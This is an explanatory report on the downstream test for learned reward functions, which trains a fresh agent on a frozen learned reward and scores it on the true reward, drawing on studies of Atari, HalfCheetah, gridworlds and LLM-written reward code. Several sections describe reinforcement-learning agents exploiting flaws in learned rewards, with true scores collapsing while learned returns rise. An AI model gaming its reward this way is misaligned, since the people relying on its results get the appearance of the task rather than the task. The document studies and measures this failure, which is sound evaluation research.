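# Testing a learned reward by training a new agent on it and scoring that agent on the true reward

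## What the test measures and how it runs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn higher numbers. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. In a video game, the reward function can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks for which it is unclear how to write the rule. Researchers therefore infer it from people's judgements or demonstrations, or have a language model draft it as code.

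A reward function obtained in one of these ways is called a learned reward, and it can be wrong. The downstream test checks it by training a new agent on the learned reward alone and then scoring that agent on the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the "rollout method" in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* and trace it to the earliest work on learning rewards from demonstrations.

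### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which, at each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and the agent's policy turns it into an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The reward function assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each step, where $s$ is the state before the action $a$ and $s'$ is the state after it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze that subtracts 1 point for each step, so the shortest path earns the highest total reward.

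An episode is one attempt at the task. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way,

$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma=1$ they all count equally. Starting positions and actions can involve chance, so what matters is the average return over many episodes, written $G_R(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. A training run starts from random network weights, lets the agent act for a fixed budget of steps, and keeps changing the weights to raise that average. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave each run about two million steps in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with keys and doors.

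### Where a learned reward comes from

Learning from preferences starts with pairs of short clips of behaviour. A person marks the better clip in each pair, and a neural network $\hat r$ learns to give the preferred clip the higher total. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

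Training fits $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted chance that a clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose total is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding a constant to every step of two equally long clips doesn't change the difference, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of $\hat r$. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero. A high value of $\hat r$ is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent is doing well.

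In that set-up, the clips come from the co-trained agent, which trains on $\hat r$ while $\hat r$ is still changing. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this agent the "sampler" in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so each method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

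Rewards written as code come out of a loop around a language model, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) breaks into stages. The model proposes reward functions in Python, the system trains a policy on each and scores it, and the model revises its proposals in the light of the results. In one round of Eureka, an early system of this kind, the model wrote eight functions for a simulated button-pressing task. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The search has a compact statement:

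$$R^*\in\arg\max_{R}\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big].$$

$\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is that policy's score. The part inside the square brackets is already a small downstream test, in which Eureka uses the benchmark's own measure of success as $F$. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) keeps the formula but has language models derive $F$ from a description of the task, for cases where nobody has defined success beforehand.

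### The procedure

1. **Learn the reward.** Preferences, demonstrations or a task description go in. A reward function $\hat r$ comes out, often together with a co-trained agent, which the experimenter sets aside.
2. **Freeze it.** From this point $\hat r$ receives no new data and no updates. Whatever rescales its output belongs to it as well: in their gridworld experiments, McKinney and colleagues froze the running normalisation of the reward along with the network.
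3. **Train a fresh agent.** The inputs are the frozen $\hat r$, the environment with its own reward hidden, a learning algorithm and a budget of steps. The agent starts from random weights and inherits nothing from the co-trained agent. A policy comes out.
4. **Score it on the true reward.** The policy, now fixed, plays a set of episodes, ideally in environment instances that no earlier step has used. Its average true return or its success rate comes out.
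5. **Compare it with a control agent.** The control agent trains on the true reward with the same algorithm, budget and seeds. The difference between the two scores comes out, and the experimenter can hold either the score or the difference against a success threshold.

Both learning the reward and training the agent involve chance, so a single run is weak evidence. For each setting they studied in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues learned the reward ten times and trained five new agents on each result, 50 in total. Training that many agents takes a lot of computation, which is one reason for using direct measures that judge a reward without training any agent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses one because training policies in its environments takes too much computation.

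Step 1 often produces a working agent, but the test trains a fresh one because a learned reward function should also be able to train other agents, such as ones with a stronger algorithm or a different architecture. Fresh agents sometimes fail on rewards whose co-trained agents did well. McKinney and colleagues grant that if someone only needs a policy for one fixed environment, the co-trained agent is enough and the reward can be discarded. In that case, however, the method has learned a policy and used the reward only as a step toward it.

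### Regret

Let $\pi^*_R$ be a policy that is optimal for the true reward $R$. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is the true return it gives up:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_R(\pi)=G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi).$$

The best possible regret is zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a misspecified reward as one whose optimal policy has a regret above zero.

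In most environments nobody has $\pi^*_R$ to hand, and the control agent stands in for it. The fresh agent's regret then splits into two parts:

$$\big[G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi_{\text{control}})\big]+\big[G_R(\pi_{\text{control}})-G_R(\pi_{\text{fresh}})\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the learning algorithm loses even when it trains on the true reward. The second is how much the result changes when the learned reward replaces the true one. Step 5 measures only the second bracket.

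Gleave and colleagues report results from PointMaze, a task where a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Over nine training seeds, the control agents averaged a true return of −5.19, and agents trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged −5.57, a gap of 0.38. New agents trained on two rewards learned from demonstrations scored −27.3 and −30.7. In a second version of the maze, with the wall moved, agents trained on the preference reward scored −5.04 and the control agents −6.59, so the gap was negative. Chance may explain some of that difference, but control agents are not optimal, and a learned reward can guide an agent to the goal better than the true reward does. Christiano and colleagues suggest this explanation for the tasks on which agents trained from human feedback outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

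A large positive gap also needs careful interpretation. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when a trained agent fails, it is often unclear whether the reward or the training went wrong. If a control agent succeeds, the task is not too hard for the algorithm, but the learned reward could still be hard to learn from even if its best policy is right.

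### Two meanings of "seed"

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same random choices. Reinforcement learning papers use the word for two different sets of choices.

An environment seed fixes one instance of the environment. In Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, it determines a level's look, layout and starting positions, according to *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023). A training seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the initial weights and exploratory actions.

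A sample size can count environment seeds or training seeds. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, reports scores from 100 environment seeds (201 to 300) but uses a single training seed, 42, which controls initial weights, action sampling and the order of the data. Its scores therefore show how one trained policy per method performs in 100 unfamiliar environments. Metoyer uses 20 seeds per reward and task, each for a separate training run, which shows how reliably a reward produces good agents. Judging a learned reward requires several seeds of both kinds.

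Setting the two seeds separately also has a practical benefit, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. If one global seed drives everything and two agents have networks of different sizes, the larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, and from then on "seed 0" produces different worlds for the two agents. With separate seeds, both agents can be tested in the same worlds, so a real difference between them shows up in fewer runs.

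### Why the test needs a benchmark

Step 4 requires a true reward that a computer can evaluate, but the tasks for which people want learned rewards lack one. Michaud and colleagues make this point about every comparison with a ground-truth reward. Christiano and colleagues evaluated their agent numerically where they knew the true reward and by watching videos of it where they did not.

The test is therefore used almost entirely on benchmarks, meaning games, mazes and simulated robots with a built-in reward that the experimenter can hide from the agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) says that such a reward allows objective scoring and can also replace the human judge in step 1, because a program can answer each comparison by looking up which clip earned more points. The true reward then affects step 1, but only through these answers.

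Since a benchmark that already has a good reward does not need a learned one, the result is useful for choosing between methods of reward learning. This assumes that a method that does well on known rewards will also do well on unknown ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the test to compare six published systems under equal training budgets on four suites of simulated control tasks. REvolve led on three of the four suites, and the other five systems were hard to tell apart. The assumption is weaker where the benchmark's own reward is a poor measure of what people want. In the same paper, two hand-scripted policies scored well on a humanoid robot's rewards for walking and crawling, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

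### A maze whose exit moves

From here on, this report uses an invented example. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of an 11-by-11 maze, and the environment seed determines the walls. Every episode lasts 100 steps. The true reward is 1 on the step when the agent first reaches the exit and 0 on all other steps. An episode's undiscounted true return is therefore 1 if the agent reaches the exit and 0 otherwise, so the average return over episodes is the success rate.

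People compare clips from these mazes, and in every maze they see, the exit is in the top-right corner. They prefer clips in which the agent gets closer to the exit, but it also gets closer to the corner in those clips, so the comparisons fit either goal equally well. Suppose the network learns to reward closeness to the corner, regardless of where the exit is. Its reward on each step is $\hat r = 1 - d/20$, where $d$ is the number of steps from the agent to the top-right corner.

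When the test uses the old kind of maze with held-out environment seeds, the best policy under $\hat r$ takes the shortest route to the corner, where the exit is, and stays there. Suppose the fresh agent succeeds in 97 of 100 mazes and the control agent in 98. Every exit is within reach, so an optimal agent would succeed in all 100, and the fresh agent's regret is 0.03. The learned reward passes because the held-out seeds change the walls but not the exit's location, so the test doesn't reveal that $\hat r$ rewards reaching the corner rather than the exit.

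The test can be repeated in mazes with the exit in a random place, with both agents trained there from the start. In one such maze, the corner is 20 steps from the start and the exit is at the end of a five-step dead end in the other direction. Going straight to the corner and waiting there earns a learned return of 90.5, made up of 10.5 on the way and 80 after arrival. Visiting the exit first adds ten steps and lowers the total to 79.25. This detour earns the entire true return but lowers the learned return by 11.25, so an agent that maximises $\hat r$ skips it. If the fresh agent now succeeds in 20 mazes of 100, those where the exit happens to lie on its route, and the control agent succeeds in 96, regret rises to 0.80, and the control agent's failures account for only 0.04 of it.

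Both agents need to train in the new mazes, because an agent trained only in the old ones can learn the wrong policy even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agents ignored it and ran to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a later version of this maze, credits the idea to Hubinger in 2019. In the invented example the reward itself is wrong, but a control agent trained only in the old mazes could fail in the new ones in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' agents, and the comparison would no longer isolate the reward as the cause.

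The closest real experiment is in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024). In one of their grid tasks, the goal is in its usual place in 90% of training mazes but can appear elsewhere in the test mazes. They learned rewards from preferences and then trained agents on them. The mean true return over five seeds was 3.51 with standard preference learning and 7.21 with their own method, which picks the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Across their tasks, the number of seeds that ended with a reward for the wrong goal determined a method's average.

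## Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

As McKinney and colleagues point out, previous work mostly reported the co-trained agent's score. That score is weak evidence about the final reward function, because the agent spent most of its training on earlier versions of it.

### What the co-trained agent's score leaves out

In the Atari experiments described below, the reward could change 500 times in a run, once every 100,000 steps. The co-trained agent's policy reflects training on the whole sequence of rewards, while a fresh agent trains only on the last version. The co-trained agent may therefore have learned something from an early version that the last one no longer clearly rewards.

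*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen in GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. A network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. In each round, the network is updated slightly to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's latest behaviour. Late in training the agent already behaves well, so the network can lose its earlier ability to recognise bad behaviour. The frozen reward may then give poor guidance to a fresh agent, which starts out behaving badly.

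When the reward is learned from preferences, people also correct it while the co-trained agent trains. If the agent finds a way to earn a high learned reward without doing the task, that behaviour soon appears in the clips, people mark it as worse, and the next version of the reward scores it lower. This process fixes only the loopholes that the co-trained agent finds, and it stops when the reward is frozen, so any new loopholes that a fresh agent finds stay open.

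The comparisons also cover only the places where the co-trained agent went. In the maze example, suppose it soon learned to head for the top-right corner and never entered a dead end ten steps from the start in the other direction. No clip shows the end of that passage, so the network's output there is arbitrary. Suppose it is 1.2 per step, while the corner gives 1. A fresh agent starts by wandering at random and may well find the dead end. Going straight there and staying earns a learned return of 106.95, compared with 90.5 for the corner, but a true return of 0. The co-trained agent still succeeds in the same maze with the same reward function because it never went there during training.

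### Frozen rewards in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, includes an early experiment with frozen rewards. They trained agents on nine games while learning a reward from comparisons, with a program answering 6,800 of them per run. For each game, they froze the reward from the best seed and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not score significantly better than the co-trained ones in any game, and they scored much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This was despite the advantages of using the best seed's reward and having a finished reward from the first step, when the co-trained agents had to start with a crude one.

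In those three games, the agent's return under the learned reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. The training worked, but it taught the agent to exploit errors in the learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues had also checked the learned rewards by plotting them against the true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, and in Montezuma's Revenge they agreed when the program gave the answers. But the stretches came from policies that had already trained successfully, so the plots could not show what the reward would do elsewhere. The match was also less close over the short stretches, which the paper links to the loopholes, because a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment can be exploitable. For example, if the network's output rises just before the agent touches a key, the agent might collect the reward repeatedly by approaching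 and backing away.

The researchers had added these three games to the usual set because they are hard to explore. Two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, also give points so rarely that many pairs of clips contain none, and the network learns little from those pairs.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that feedback should continue throughout training, because they saw agents persistently exploit the learned reward only when it was frozen. This is sound advice for training one good Atari agent. But the exploitation also means that in three of the nine games, the final reward function was not good enough to train a new agent.

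### HalfCheetah and the two-room grid

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes these failures better or worse. In HalfCheetah, a program answered 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, sampling its answers from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. The comparisons came in 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the co-trained agent trained per round, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 steps (8 million in total). For each training length, they trained five fresh agents on each of ten learned rewards, using the same algorithm and settings as the co-trained agent.

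Larger budgets raised the true return of co-trained agents but lowered that of fresh agents. An experimenter who looked only at co-trained agents would have chosen the largest budget, which produced the worst rewards for training new agents.

The paper's explanation is that most of the data come from high-reward regions. With 160,000 steps between rounds, the program standing in for human raters has compared few clips by the time the co-trained agent runs well, so most comparisons are between two good runs. In a dataset from one of the 8-million-step runs, most clips had high true reward, while a dataset from a 1-million-step run covered the range more evenly. A new agent first needs a reward that distinguishes a stumble from a fall, but a network trained mostly on fast running has little basis for making that distinction.

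This remains a hypothesis, because the budget changed both the co-trained agent and the data, and the paper has no run that changes only the data. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner, training the co-trained agent for longer did not make the fresh agents significantly worse, although the learned reward moved further from the true one by a direct measure. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid the co-trained agent either finds the best policy or explores too little for reward learning to work at all, so there is no gradual decline.

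Their other experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Co-trained agents soon learn to stay there, which means that few clips show the outside room and the reward network's output for those cells is largely unconstrained. With a single reward network, results varied widely over 20 seeds. Some fresh agents did substantially better than their co-trained counterparts, and almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero.

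The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. Each network was trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. Every fresh agent now did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained agents' scores hardly changed, so they did not reflect the improvement.

The proposed cause is spuriously high rewards in places the data do not cover. An agent that maximises return seeks out the highest reward it can reach, so a single cell with a large upward error can decide its behaviour. Averaging the rewards from an ensemble of networks shrinks such errors. If five networks make independent errors of the same typical size, the average error has a standard deviation $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of one network's. Networks that learn from overlapping data share some of their errors, so the real reduction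 is smaller. McKinney and colleagues did find that the highest learned reward in the grid was lower with the ensemble.

They are cautious about generalizing from these results, because HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially a linear function of what the robot observes and does, and both grids are tiny. They do not know whether the same causes explain the Atari failures, or whether ensembles and shorter training of the co-trained agent would help at a larger scale. An ensemble might have helped on Atari, where the rewards came from single networks, but the experiment did not include one.

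### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Sapora and colleagues found the same weakness in rewards learned from demonstrations. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert demonstrations for each of several simulated robots, then trained new agents on the final reward in the environment the demonstrations came from. The new agents' true return was negative for Ant, a four-legged robot. For Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it levelled off well below the expert's.

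They attribute this problem to GAIL's small training steps. Older methods trained an agent to completion on every version of the reward, in effect running a downstream test in each round. GAIL trains the agent only briefly between reward updates, which saves much computation but doesn't ensure that the final reward can train an agent from scratch.

Three remedies address the gaps described above. The reward network keeps learning from all of the agent's stored past behaviour, including its clumsy early attempts. The method averages the rewards from five networks, each paired with its own agent. It also occasionally resets an agent to random weights, so that the reward has to work for untrained agents while it can still change. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did significantly better, given enough training time.

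### Training budget and starting point

The length of the fresh agent's training can reverse the test's result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested imperfect human-written rewards that a network had corrected using preferences. They trained new policies on the corrected rewards, with new seeds, in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose monitoring. The results were near-optimal in all three. When they trained for more steps than they had used while learning the correction, the pandemic policy improved but the glucose policy got worse.

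They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. That makes sense for anyone who needs a glucose policy now, but it implies that the reward is safe only up to a certain amount of optimisation. A downstream test that stopped at that number of steps would have passed the reward without revealing the limit.

A fresh agent starts from random weights, but recent experiments often start from a policy that already works to some degree. This warm start skips the stage when the agent most needs guidance, and the agent begins near the behaviour covered by the data used to learn the reward. Passing the test from a warm start is therefore weaker evidence for the reward than passing from random weights, and failing is stronger evidence against it.

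In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used seven tasks whose observed reward contains a loophole. Four were grid tasks, one new and three from earlier work. The other three were standard simulated robot tasks to which they added loopholes. They trained a network on early data, in which the loophole did not occur, to predict the reward. They then froze the network and let a pretrained agent continue learning from its predictions. Over ten seeds per task, these agents matched control agents in five of the seven tasks but not in the other two.

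One of the failures, in a grid called Absent Supervisor, fits the pattern of missing data. The shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present during pretraining but is missing half the time in the full task. Nine of the ten agents scored below the worst control agent.

Ant is one of the five successes, but the agent failed in one of its ten seeds. In that seed, its predicted return rose far above any true return it could have achieved, while its true performance collapsed. This barely changed the average across seeds, so the task still counts as a match.

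*CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies from a warm start against frozen rewards and scores them on 512 evaluation seeds. One failure it tracks is handling the wrong object. To test whether this failure becomes more common because the reward scores it too highly, the researchers multiplied their visual reward, Robometer, by a frozen verifier's estimate of the probability of success. Training on the product raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points (±3.6) but changed the rate of wrong-object failures by only −0.6 points (±2.8). The verifier had learned partly from the behaviour of policies previously optimised against learned rewards, which may have helped it recognise the failures that such training produces.

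### Reward scale and learning algorithm

Experimenters often rescale a learned reward before training an agent on it. If every episode has the same length, multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the ranking of policies. Rescaling can still affect training, because a suitable learning rate depends on the size of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.05 by trial and describe the choice as important for stable training. A fresh agent trained on the same reward at a different scale can fail because of the scale alone.

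The added constant can change which policy is best when episodes can end early. Suppose the maze episode ended at the exit instead of lasting 100 steps, with the exit in the top-right corner and the learned reward still $1-d/20$. Walking to the exit would earn 10.5, while stopping one step short and waiting until step 100 would earn 86.45, so the best policy would never reach the exit. Subtracting 1 from every step changes the totals to −9.5 and −13.55, which makes walking to the exit the best policy. The two rewards predict identical preferences between clips of equal length, but only the second would pass the test.

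The choice of algorithm also has a large effect. Ibarz and colleagues compared their co-trained agents, which used DQN without demonstrations, with earlier agents that used A3C. The DQN agents scored higher in the racing game Enduro (1,600 against 0) but lower in Q*bert (5,800 against 13,000). This is a rough comparison because the two sets of agents had different numbers of preference comparisons and each learned its own reward.

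In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect by holding the reward fixed. Their gridworld has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

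They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions with a simple algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the functions by true score. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is, ties aside, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave $\tau=0.07$, so the two rankings agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate gave $\tau=0.11$.

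Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the highest agreement between any two algorithms was 0.25, for PPO and A2C. DDQN and A2C agreed no better than chance. On one reward function, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes of training, while A2C agents averaged 107. The researchers chose this case because the gap was extreme. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000.

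These correlations are low, but some features of the study push them down. The score counts every step of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if those agents end up excellent. Experts wrote the 107 reward functions by hand for a single small world, and all of them make the right policy optimal in at least the easier layouts. A set that also contained plainly wrong rewards would probably have produced more agreement, because every competent algorithm would rank those near the bottom. The study is good evidence that one algorithm's ranking of roughly acceptable rewards need not hold for another, but much weaker evidence that the test cannot separate good rewards from bad ones.

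Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for this world. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The criterion is generous, because the discarded reward could have done worse with the other two algorithms. But people commonly adjust a reward until their own agent learns from it.

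### A bad reward or failed training

These results lead to the main objection to the downstream test, which is that its score depends on how well the training works as well as on the quality of the reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. A good reward can look poor because the algorithm is unstable, its settings are unsuitable or the seed is unlucky. They add that a flawed reward can look strong when an agent exploits it for high returns. This happens only if the experimenter measures return with the learned reward or another flawed score, because exploitation lowers the score on a sound true reward. A flawed reward can still pass if training is too short or too weak for the agent to find the flaw, as the glucose policy shows.

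Control agents trained on the true reward answer part of the objection. If they fail too, the experiment shows little about the learned reward. *CriticHack* includes runs that train for task completion, and success rose by 12 to 19 points in all of them, so the training method can learn the task. In a similar check on Atari, the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 42,500 in Private Eye and 106,000 in Hero when trained on the true reward, so it could learn both games.

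Control agents have a further use that costs no extra training. The experimenter can run the frozen reward over the control agent's episodes and look for this pattern:

$$G_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{fresh}})\ge G_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{control}})\quad\text{while}\quad G_R(\pi_{\text{fresh}})<G_R(\pi_{\text{control}}).$$

When both inequalities hold, the learned reward gives the worse behaviour at least as high a return as the better one, and better training would not change that. In the maze with the moved exit, going straight to the corner earned a higher learned return than the detour through the exit, so the reward is at fault. The Atari curves show the same problem within a single run, since the later policy had a higher learned return but a lower game score than the earlier one.

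If the fresh agent's learned return is instead lower than the control agent's, training has missed a policy that scores higher on the learned reward, so the training is at least partly at fault. The reward may also be wrong, but this run cannot show whether it is.

A reward can be right but slow to learn from. Sapora and colleagues explain why learning from demonstrations doesn't prevent this. The method compares the expert's total reward with the agent's, and a potential-shaping term cancels out of both totals, so the learning process doesn't favour a version of the reward that teaches quickly. Even their improved rewards needed long training on Walker and Ant. They searched for a shaping term to speed it up, and new agents then learned markedly faster. If adding such a term lets a fresh agent succeed where an earlier one failed, the original reward was slow to learn from rather than wrong.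 But the search takes a lot of computation, with 300 generations of 64 candidates, or 19,200 shortened training runs, for each task.

Using several training seeds helps separate bad luck from a bad reward, especially in a nested design such as that of McKinney and colleagues, who trained five agents on each of ten rewards. If all five agents fail on some rewards and all five succeed on others, the rewards differ. If every reward has both successes and failures, the training is unreliable or the reward is hard to learn from.

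Using more than one algorithm guards against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe, but split results need interpretation. If DDQN succeeds on a reward and A2C fails, the reward can evidently lead an agent to good behaviour. It has still partly failed by the standard of McKinney and colleagues, who want a learned reward to train other kinds of agents. That standard makes ease of learning one of the qualities under test, which somewhat weakens the objection that a reward may fail only because it is hard to learn from.

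In small worlds the experimenter can compute the best policy directly, so failures can't be blamed on training or the choice of learning algorithm. McKinney and colleagues solved for a near-optimal policy under each learned reward in their two-room grid. Booth and colleagues used the same method to check the rewards their participants submitted. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

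A learned reward can pass all of these checks and still compute the wrong thing. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network in a grid where the goal appears in one of two corners. The network's output was close to 1 when no goal was visible and close to 0 otherwise, which rewarded reaching the goal because the agent covers the goal when it gets there. Agents trained on this reward did almost as well as control agents, even in a second grid with goals in both corners. If the grid had contained an object that erased the goals, agents trained on this reward would have gone to that object instead.

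Wang and colleagues also object to the compute required, which these checks multiply. Training five fresh agents with each of two algorithms on each of ten learned rewards takes 100 runs, not counting control agents. This is practical for simulated robots. Opryshko and colleagues report 65 minutes for a million-step HalfCheetah run on an eighth of an Nvidia H100 chip, so 100 such runs would take about 108 hours on the same hardware. For large language models, Wang and colleagues consider the compute needed to retrain a policy for every candidate reward prohibitive.

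## Holding out environment seeds

An agent can reach the exit of a maze because it has learned to find exits or because it has memorised that maze. Similarly, a learned reward can be right in the instances that supplied its data and wrong in others. Scoring the agent in new instances can detect both problems, but interpreting the score requires knowing which environment seeds each earlier step used.

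### Three sets of seeds

Let A be the environment seeds used to collect the reward's data, such as the mazes in the clips that people compared. Let B be the seeds on which the new agent trains, and C the seeds on which the experimenter scores it. The table covers the cases where any two of these sets are either identical or share no seeds.

| Seeds | New to the reward during the agent's training | New to the agent during scoring | What the score tests |
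|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = C | No | No | Nothing new, only whether the frozen reward can train another agent |
| A = B, C separate | No | Yes | The agent's generalisation |
| B = C, A separate | Yes | No | The reward's generalisation |
| A, B and C all separate | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A = C, B separate | Yes | Yes | Both, but C is not held out |

Scoring on C uses only the true reward, so new seeds in C test the policy. Only new seeds in B test the learned reward on unfamiliar instances. Suppose an experimenter learns a reward from 500 levels, trains an agent on the same 500 and scores the agent on 1,000 others. A high score shows that the policy works on new levels, but not that the learned reward could train an agent on them.

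For the same reason, an overlap between A and C does no direct harm. It can do indirect harm if the experimenter used scores on A to choose the reward's settings, because the final score then benefits from that choice.

Testing a learned reward in its original environment can still be worthwhile, because a reward that fails there doesn't need to be tested in new ones. McKinney and colleagues mention generalising to new environments as one purpose of learning a reward, yet many of their newly trained agents failed even though the environment hadn't changed.

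Some experimenters hold out part of the data used to learn the reward. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote reward code from demonstrations in BabyAI, a family of generated grid worlds with tasks such as opening a door of a given colour. The code had to rate the final states of an expert's attempts above the states that a random agent visited. The model was given at most 16 attempts per task. On the nearly 1,000 held-out attempts per task, the code reached 100% accuracy in all 20 tasks.

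Agents trained on such code mostly matched control agents, but in a task called OpenMatchingDoor they succeeded 35% of the time and the control agents 79%. Accuracy on held-out data therefore did not guarantee that the reward could train an agent. One possible cause is that the held-out attempts came only from an expert and a random agent, while an agent in training also visits states that neither of them reaches. When a reward sorts the data well but trains agents badly, the researchers assume that it gives too little guidance along the way.

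### What the control agent adds

Suppose the fresh agent succeeds in 88% of episodes on B and 50% on C. Agents usually do worse on unfamiliar instances, even when they train on the true reward, so these two numbers alone don't show that the reward is at fault. A control agent trained on the same B and scored on the same C provides the comparison. Say it scores 0.90 on B and 0.70 on C. Then

$$\underbrace{(0.88-0.50)}_{\text{fresh agent's drop}}-\underbrace{(0.90-0.70)}_{\text{control agent's drop}}=0.38-0.20=0.18.$$

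The agent trained on the true reward drops by 0.20, so 0.20 of the fresh agent's 0.38 drop is ordinary. The other 0.18 is attributable to the learned reward, because only the reward differs between the two agents. If B shares no seeds with A, the gap of 0.02 on B also shows that the learned reward trained an agent almost as well as the true reward did in instances that supplied none of the learned reward's data.

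The learned reward can cause a drop in the true score even on levels where it isn't used, because it has already influenced the policy. Suppose B is small and most of its exits are along the right-hand wall. If the learned reward also encourages the agent to stay near that wall, the agent's true score on B will barely suffer. On C, where exits are spread more evenly, the agent will miss many of them by staying near the wall.

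The subtraction assumes that the ordinary drop is equally large for both agents, but two other assumptions give similar answers. The control agent keeps 78% of its score when it moves to C. If the fresh agent had kept the same percentage, it would have scored 0.68, which again attributes 0.18 of its drop to the reward. If the odds of success instead fall by the same factor for both agents, the reward accounts for 0.16. The answers would differ more if the two agents had started from very different scores on B.

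Chance matters more, because the result combines four noisy scores. With 100 independent episodes per score, the standard error of the 0.18 is about 0.08, and with 1,000 it is about 0.03. These standard errors reflect only random variation between episodes. Training runs also vary by chance, so the comparison needs several agents of each kind.

### Levels from a generator

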